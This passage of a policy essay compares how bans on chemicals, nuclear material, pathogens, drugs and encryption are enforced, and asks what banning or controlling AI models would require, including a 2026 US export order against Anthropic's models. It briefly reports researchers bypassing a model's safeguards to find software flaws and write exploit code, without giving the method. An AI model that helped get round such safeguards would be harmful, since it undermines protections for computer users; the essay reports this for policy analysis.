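OPCW members must declare their relevant chemicals and plants every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). In Britain, an office in the energy ministry handles declarations, inspections and licences (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). The OPCW also monitors trade in the listed chemicals (OPCW, *Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2026). If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes and the buyer reports importing 30, one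 or both countries must explain the difference.

Inspectors then visit a sample of plants to check the declarations and look for Schedule 1 chemicals. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) gets at least 24 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 1 plant, 48 hours for Schedule 2 and 120 hours for the rest. India hosted 22 inspections in 2023. The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative.

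The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could inspect nearly 5,000 plants, according to an older OPCW count. About 85 percent of them make no listed chemicals, but inspectors still visit these plants because their owners could convert the equipment to make weapons. More than 80 countries have plants open to inspection, according to the OPCW.

For 2026, OPCW members approved 210 industry inspections and a budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW 2025). The organisation has about 500 staff, including a little over 100 inspectors. If inspectors chose plants at random, 210 inspections a year would reach each plant about once every 24 years. They inspect riskier plants more often, so inspections of ordinary plants are even less frequent.

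The number of OPCW inspections has fallen from 241 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2025 statement to the annual conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India objected to the reduction. The members approved a return to 241 in 2027, although they were due to discuss changes to that year's budget in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

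Infrequent inspections may be enough for companies, since a dye maker has little to gain from producing nerve gas. Governments are more likely to want chemical weapons, and the convention has worked well with those that admitted to having them. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all of it had been destroyed. According to NACWC, fourteen countries declared 97 weapons factories and either destroyed them or converted them to civilian use.

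### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention provides challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would instead let a single member of its council block a surprise inspection.

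The accused government may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter. It can also keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they arrive, which is long enough to move some weapons but probably not to remove every chemical trace.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A government that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. An inspection that found nothing would also make a guilty state look innocent. Members have preferred to arrange special missions case by case. The OPCW's head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that its staff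 cannot start an investigation themselves.

The organisation still trains for challenge inspections, but many members have neglected the practical arrangements. By May 2025, 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

Factory inspections also do little to stop soldiers from using chemicals that are easy to get. OPCW teams confirmed that CS, a tear gas the convention bans as a weapon of war, was present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Dutch military intelligence reported in July 2025 that Russian troops were also using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces (IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025)). Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons.

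### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries shipped the chemicals out and destroyed them, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 weapons factories that Syria had declared.

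Inspectors soon noticed inconsistencies in the declaration. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syrian forces meanwhile went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, but Syria did nothing. The next year the other members took away its vote, which they had never done to a member before.

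The hidden weapons turned up only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW now suspects that over 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them, as AP (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*.

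Inspectors confirmed in August that 42 of the newly discovered bombs no longer existed (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Syria's UN envoy said the country had not destroyed chemical materials on its soil for more than a decade (L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026)).

By May, inspectors had visited only a little over 20 of the declared and suspected locations. They had learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating the disappearance. The new government wants to cooperate but lacks the equipment, money and trained people to destroy what it finds, so Syria's own lack of state capacity now hinders enforcement of the ban.

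The OPCW needed only a small team to discover that Assad's government was lying about its chemical weapons. But the OPCW could not find the hidden weapons while that government controlled the country, and more inspectors would not have changed that. The original deal still removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad could otherwise have used.

### Accounting for nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Getting either is the hardest step in building a bomb, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Both come from large, expensive plants, which gives governments a place to control the supply.

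In 1946 American officials proposed a UN authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery in the world and run its own reactors. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on that proposal. Governments later settled for a much narrower agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to acquire them. Those members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

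The inspections resemble a financial audit. A plant starts a period with a stock B, receives R, ships out S and ends with a stock E. The material unaccounted for, M, is:

M = B + R − S − E

If nobody has stolen anything and every measurement is perfect, M, the material unaccounted for, is zero. Real measurements have errors, which matter more at larger plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so 80 kilograms would be enough for ten.

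Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. Cameras record anyone who moves fuel between visits.

Governments still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three test-ban inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to the American online magazine War on the Rocks. Both figures were political judgements rather than seismological ones.

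In the mid-2020s the IAEA's safeguards department had about 900 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors, and a regular budget of roughly €165 million a year. It covered about 1,300 facilities and other locations, and its inspectors made around 3,000 visits a year. National regulators do much of the daily guarding and recording of nuclear material.

### From Iraq to Iran

Inspectors who check only declared nuclear material can miss a whole weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found its declared fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no right to enter. Investigators uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

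In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. It requires governments to declare uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can detect microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

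The wider access let inspectors examine more of the nuclear industry but did not extend to homes. Many discoveries still depend on spies. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 before IAEA inspectors had seen it. Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme after American and British intelligence tracked its suppliers. The IAEA's budget does not include this intelligence work, which is an important part of the cost of enforcement.

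North Korea is a better example of successful inspection and failed enforcement. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Years of negotiations, aid and threats followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material quickly, as happened in Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. The IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

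Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared. Vermeer quotes his prediction that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. Inspections are only part of the reason, because American alliances also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own.

### The treaty without inspectors

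The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Its office in Geneva has about four staff. Members promise to report each year on their high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Only a little over half do so, and nobody checks the reports.

The accounting used for nuclear material would not work for germs, because they multiply. Someone could take a few drops from a vial and grow a large batch elsewhere, and the laboratory's records would still look correct. War on the Rocks also points out that one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons but disagreed over company secrets, defensive research and export controls. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

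The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not make the Soviet Union let inspectors in. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence after he defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

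Inspectors might not have exposed the programme. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw test chambers and production equipment that seemed unsuited to vaccine research. Their hosts had cleaned the buildings and prepared innocent explanations. The visitors left more suspicious but without proof, much as the OPCW's inspectors did in Syria. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny.

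### What drug prohibition takes

Three UN treaties, from 1961, 1971 and 1988, require nearly every country to restrict drugs such as heroin, cocaine and amphetamines to medical and scientific use. The International Narcotics Control Board, which oversees the treaties, has 13 members and a small secretariat. It compares governments' reports on legal production and trade, much as the Ozone Secretariat does for refrigerants. Licensed companies make most legal opioids, and very little goes missing in shipment between countries.

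The illegal trade has no such companies to regulate. Farmers can grow coca or opium poppies on remote hillsides, and chemists can make methamphetamine in a shed. Fentanyl is so strong that a few tonnes of the pure drug could supply the illegal American market for a year. Buyers and sellers want secrecy, so the police seldom hear from a victim and have to look for the crime themselves, with informers, searches and undercover purchases. American judges also authorise wiretaps for drug crimes more often than for any other kind.

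The US government spent about $44 billion on drug control in 2024. More than half went to treatment and prevention, leaving about $20 billion for police, prosecutors, prisons, border patrols and operations abroad. That is around 70 times the combined annual budgets of the OPCW and the IAEA's safeguards department. The Drug Enforcement Administration has about 10,000 employees. These figures exclude state and local police, who make most drug arrests.

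American police made 1.56 million drug arrests in 2019, about 87 percent of them for possession. The annual number has since fallen below a million. On a typical day, American prisons and jails hold about 360,000 people whose most serious offence involves drugs. Worldwide, drug offenders are about a fifth of all prisoners, or more than 2 million people.

### What the police have achieved

Drugs remain easy to buy despite all this. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 316 million people used an illegal drug in 2023, including cannabis. It put cocaine production that year at a record 3,708 tonnes, a third more than in 2022. Police and customs officers seized 2,275 tonnes of cocaine, also a record, but seized cocaine is often diluted, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

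Seizures have little effect partly because drugs are cheap to replace. Suppose that a kilogram of cocaine costs $2,000 in Colombia and $28,000 when it reaches an American wholesaler. If police seize half of all shipments, a trafficker has to buy two kilograms to deliver one, and the extra kilogram adds $2,000, or about 7 percent of the wholesale price. Smugglers' pay and compensation for the risk of prison make up much more of the price than the drug itself.

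A 2013 study of government data by Dan Werb and colleagues found that the prices of heroin, cocaine and cannabis in the United States, adjusted for purity, fell by at least 80 percent between 1990 and 2007. Prohibition still makes drugs much more expensive than they would be in a legal market, and some people probably use less as a result. That effect is hard to measure because no country has legalised heroin or cocaine for general sale in recent decades.

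Shutting down major suppliers can help enforce a drug ban for a while. In May 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity mostly recovered within 18, as producers found other suppliers.

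The Taliban achieved a longer interruption. They banned opium poppies in Afghanistan in 2022, and UN surveys found that the area under cultivation fell by 95 percent the following year. It was still very low in 2025. Poppy fields are easy to see, and the Taliban could destroy them without worrying about elections or courts. Farmers lost most of their opium income, and Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest producer. In Michael Mann's terms, despotic power made up for weak infrastructural power, but only within one country and for a crop that is hard to hide.

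### When drugs are a fair comparison

Drug prohibition is a fair guide to banning something that small groups can make from common materials, hide easily and sell to many willing buyers. American drivers who bought smuggled CFC-12 in the 1990s were somewhat like drug users in their willingness to buy a banned product, but that market shrank as their old cars wore out, while drugs attract new users every year.

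Drugs are a poor comparison for nuclear weapons, because uranium can't be enriched in a small workshop and only governments can realistically afford to try. They are also a poor comparison for human cloning, because hardly anyone wants a clone and a customer would need one successful pregnancy rather than a new supply every week. Embryo editing could become somewhat more like the drug trade if it became reliable and popular.

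Much of the expansion of drug policing was also a political choice. Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts as a crime in 2001 and remained in all three treaties. Drug offenders fell from over 40 percent of its sentenced prisoners that year to about 16 percent in 2019. A government can ban the supply of something without arresting everyone who has it. Under the ozone treaty, for example, people could keep their old refrigerators.

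In another respect, the comparison with drugs may make enforcement look too easy. Drug laws can reduce harm even if they stop only some sales. But in Bostrom's worst cases a single violation is ruinous, so a police force that missed as many violations as drug squads do would offer almost no protection.

### Seven bans compared

The table applies the five measures to each ban. The American and British figures stand in for national enforcement where no worldwide total exists.

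| Ban | Parties watched | Permanent staff and yearly budget | Legal powers | Reach into private life | Duration | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | About 20 main CFC makers in 1987, plus importers and users | Secretariat: 17 posts, $5.9 million. National offices: perhaps 600 people. Aid fund: about $230 million | Reports, licences, trade bans | Almost none | Since 1987, no end date | Smuggling in the 1990s; secret CFC-11 production in China |
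| Cloning and embryo editing | Fertility clinics, about 130 clinics and laboratories in Britain | British regulator: 75 staff, £8 million, mostly for other work | Licences, inspections, prison | Patients' medical records | Since the 1990s in many countries, no end date | Three edited children; no verified clone |
| Gain-of-function research (US funding rules) | More than 2,500 institutions that NIH funds | One federal review body, agency staff and university committees | Loss of funding for up to five years | Almost none | 2014–2017, and again since 2025 | EcoHealth barred from funding after a dispute over records |
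| Chemical weapons | Nearly 5,000 industrial plants, plus military sites | OPCW: about 500 staff, €82.9 million | Declarations, routine inspections, unused challenge inspections | Almost none | Since 1997, no end date | Syria; tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons in new countries | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | IAEA safeguards: about 900 staff, €165 million | Audits, seals, cameras, wider access in over 140 countries | Background checks on nuclear workers | Since 1970, no end date | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria |
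| Biological weapons | None routinely | About four staff | Voluntary reports in practice | None | Since 1975, no end date | The Soviet programme |
| Drugs | Potentially everyone | US federal enforcement alone: about $20 billion | Searches, wiretaps, seizure of property, prison | Deep | Since 1961 under the present treaties, no end date | Hundreds of millions of users a year |

Of the seven bans, only drug prohibition has brought broad state expansion. Enforcement of the other six has stayed fairly narrow, where officials could watch a limited number of sites or few people wanted the banned product. A narrow ban can still fail badly, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Governments left the biological weapons ban almost unenforced because they could not agree on inspections, so its tiny staff does not show that enforcing it would take few people.

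Spending on enforcement is a poor guide to how well a ban works. Drug prohibition has by far the most police and violations, but governments hired many of those police because so many people were breaking the law. The table cannot show how many more people would use drugs if governments spent less, or how many violations of any ban have gone undetected. The second gap matters most for biological weapons and embryo editing.

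Seven cases are very few, and the weapons treaties are not independent of one another. Diplomats finished the chemical convention soon after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, and they knew the biological convention had no inspectors. Drugs are the only case at the expensive end, and they are cheap to make, easy to hide and in wide demand, so any of these traits could explain why the ban is expensive to enforce. CFCs come closest to separating these causes, because they were also in wide demand in 1987, but so few companies made them that governments did not need to police users.

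## How software differs from chemicals, clinics and laboratories

Anyone with a copy of a program can make another, whereas people who used CFCs could not make more at home. Software is therefore much harder to control than a chemical once the public has it, although an AI model that stays on its developer's own computers can be easier to stop than a chemical.

### Copies, traces, shared uses and recall

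A smuggler who sold a tonne of CFC-12 in Miami had to buy and ship another tonne before selling more. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 model take up about 700 gigabytes, so they fit on a pocket-sized drive and can be downloaded in about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit connection. If police seize the drive, every other copy still works. The accounting that inspectors use to detect missing plutonium would not detect a copied file, because the original stays where it was.

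Making CFC-11 or enriching uranium leaves traces that laboratories can identify. A computer running a banned model uses electricity and gives off heat, as it would when editing a film. Except for the largest training runs, the evidence is on the computer itself or in what the user does with the results. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it, but outsiders would probably not notice somebody using one model to improve another.

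Lawful and banned uses of software also share the same code and machines. A fertility clinic's equipment has many lawful uses too, but the law can forbid one specific act, placing an edited embryo in a womb. Software security has no such dividing line, because defenders must find the same flaws to fix them that attackers must find to break in. Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in their hardest group for a similar reason.

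Finally, nobody can recall a file once it has spread. Drivers eventually scrapped the cars that needed CFC-12, and inspectors watched governments destroy their declared chemical weapons. Files don't wear out, and no inspector can confirm that the last copy is gone. In May 2013 the US State Department told a Texan group, Defense Distributed, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other websites kept offering them. A government intelligence memo from that year, quoted by the blogger guillermopower in *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, predicted that such files would be as hard to control as pirated music.

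Old AI models become less attractive as better ones appear. A moratorium would weaken this effect because the models people had already downloaded would stay close to the best available.

### Making, holding and using a model

A ban on AI could forbid making a model, holding a copy of it or using it. Each of these bans requires officials to watch more people than the one before.

| What the ban forbids | Who could break it | What officials would have to examine | Nearest existing ban |
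|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Companies and states with thousands of chips | Data centres and chip sales | Secret uranium enrichment |
| Holding a copy of the weights | Anyone with a large drive | Downloads, drives and computers | Images of child sexual abuse |
| Using a model for a forbidden purpose | Every user | What people ask and what they do with the answers | Personal drug use |

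The ban on images of child sexual abuse shows what it takes to enforce a ban on possessing a file. Large internet companies compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images and report the matches. Specialised American task forces make more than 10,000 arrests a year, often after searching homes and devices, and the images still circulate. The public overwhelmingly supports this work, and ordinary people have no lawful reason to own the images. A similar effort against model weights would meet far more resistance because they have many lawful uses. Fingerprinting would also be easy to evade, because a little extra training changes the file but leaves the model's abilities nearly intact.

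A ban on particular uses intrudes most on private life, because owning a copy of a model would be legal and officials would need to know what each owner did with it. A company that hosts a model (runs it on computers it controls and takes customers' requests over the internet) can do much of this monitoring. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to its Fable 5 model and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

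If a government required every company that hosts models to check what users type, it would need few officials of its own, perhaps fewer than it would need to inspect data centres. But the companies would be monitoring hundreds of millions of people. When people run a model on their own hardware, no hosting company sees what they type, so officials would have to search their computers or install monitoring software on them.

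### The American attempt to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, American law classed encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and internet users wanted strong encryption. The government tried to limit exports and to persuade Americans to adopt encryption that police could unlock.

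The export limits worked on large companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, shipped a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so computers that together tried a million a second would find the right one in about six days on average. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key is infeasible. Therefore, for several years, foreigners who used ordinary American software had encryption that a spy agency could break.

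Export limits on encryption failed against individuals. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email and files. Somebody posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

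Officials also struggled to define what they were controlling. In 1994 they ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could leave the country freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed an arms-export licence. PGP's supporters later printed its source code (the instructions as a programmer writes them) in books, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers.

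Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued because the rules stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program he had written. He won in the trial court and then, in May 1999, in a federal appeals court. Judge Betty Fletcher compared programmers' use of source code to the way "mathematicians use equations", according to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. She objected that the government could restrain speech indefinitely without clear criteria.

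This ruling no longer stands, although people often cite it as proof that the US government cannot restrict code. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000 after the government loosened the rules. That month, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify the controls. Fletcher's reasoning would also be hard to apply to model weights, because she stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody reads billions of weights to learn a researcher's ideas.

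The government's other approach was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for telephones and other devices. The chip encrypted each call and attached a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. Two federal agencies would each store half of the secret needed to decrypt that key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves and listen to the call.

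In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use the Clipper chip's encryption while preventing police from decrypting the messages. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the block of data meant to give police access was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. According to guillermopower, the chip's only significant buyer was the US Department of Justice, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

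Clipper was voluntary, so criminals could use something else. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have made it a crime, from 2000, to sell or distribute encryption that did not give police immediate access. To enforce it, officials would have had to check every encryption program sold or posted and scan private messages for unapproved encryption. Scanning might still have missed someone who encrypted a message with PGP and then again with an approved program, because police would see the PGP layer only after they decrypted the outer one.

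That bill never became law, and in January 2000 the government removed most limits on exporting retail and free encryption software. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had already urged the government to promote widespread use of encryption, because so much of the economy needed to protect information. Online shopping depended on encryption, and American companies were losing sales. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The lawsuits added pressure, and it is hard to say which of these factors mattered most.

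The encryption controls did delay the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. They are a good guide to what happens when a government tries to control how people copy and use a program, but a poor guide to a ban on training advanced AI, because one person could write PGP on a home computer but could not train an advanced AI on one.

### The order that stopped Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

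On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

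Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations let the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick cited that risk for China and Russia, among others, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, but he did not publish the evidence.

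Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit against the order.

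The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which has an interest in minimizing the danger, says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the problem or take Fable 5 offline, and was surprised that it would not cooperate.

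The government eased the order on 26 June by letting a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

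### What the order shows about hosted models

The department had a product used around the world removed within hours by sending one letter to Anthropic. It did not have to inspect a data centre or contact any users. It needed few staff because Anthropic held the model's weights and every request passed through computers the company controlled or rented.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. The June order is a counterexample if the aim is to stop a service altogether, since Anthropic itself was the control point. The argument is stronger if the aim is to cut off only foreigners. Customers did not state their nationality when they registered and could hide their location cheaply, so Anthropic would have needed to check identity documents for a vast number of them. Even then, an American could have passed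 the model's answers to anyone.

In Michael Mann's terms, the government used despotic power because it lacked the infrastructural power to act more precisely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other department had to approve the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). His bureau was then seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, though that budget covers every kind of controlled export.

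The order's legality is unclear. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that enough answers can help a rival train a similar model, a practice called distillation. But the regulations on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

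No court decided whether existing law covers hosted models. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that covers them, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

### Weights that anyone can download

Lutnick's letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had already published the model's weights. The company could have deleted its own copy and asked websites to remove theirs, but people who had downloaded the model could have kept running it. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether publicly available models, including those with open weights, had the same dangerous ability.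 Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese developer that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

On 28 June, while the order was still in force, the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported that its latest model came close to Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. guillermopower takes this as evidence that the ban was pointless, since Zhipu often publishes its models' weights. But Zhipu was making a claim about its own product, and finding flaws is only part of a cyberattack. Anthropic also had a Mythos model before June, so the claim does not show that Zhipu caught up in 19 days.

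Broader estimates put the gap between open and closed models at several months. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This measures the gap indirectly, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch's direct comparison of open and closed models in October 2025 gave an average of about three months, and Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful in practice.

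If open models trail the best hosted model by seven months, a government that permanently shut that model down would keep its abilities from the public for about that long, unless it could also stop developers from publishing similar models. The delay might be longer if open developers depend on distillation, because they could no longer train on the hosted model's outputs. The United States has little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so a longer delay would probably need China's agreement.

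Published weights still need hardware to run on. Just holding V3 in memory at its original precision would take nine H100s, so many people use such models through hosting companies. Governments could order those companies to stop, as Lutnick ordered Anthropic. That would cut off most casual users, but not someone who owns suitable hardware. A compressed version of V3 can run slowly on a desktop computer that cost about $10,000 in 2025.

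## Whether computer chips give inspectors something to count

Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cannot be copied the way a model's weights can. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could watch those companies much as they watched the twenty or so firms that once made nearly all CFCs. The United States has tried part of this since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The controls have limited China's supply, but several hundred thousand chips have probably got through.

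### The companies that make AI chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, write that one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss.

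The later steps depend on almost as few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Scher and colleagues think most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that only two or three plants can run.

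Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, whereas foam makers in China could buy CFC-11 from small illegal plants. China has come closest to making everything at home. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told the science magazine Nautilus that China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still imports some of the parts.

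China also has a chip industry, though a much smaller one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A worldwide limit on chips would have to cover Huawei's suppliers, so China would have to admit inspectors to factories that it built largely to escape foreign control.

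### How many chips have a known owner

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20.2 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units "chips", but the total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents, where a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 units.

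Seven American companies account for the whole 15.7 million. The table combines figures from several of Epoch's pages.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
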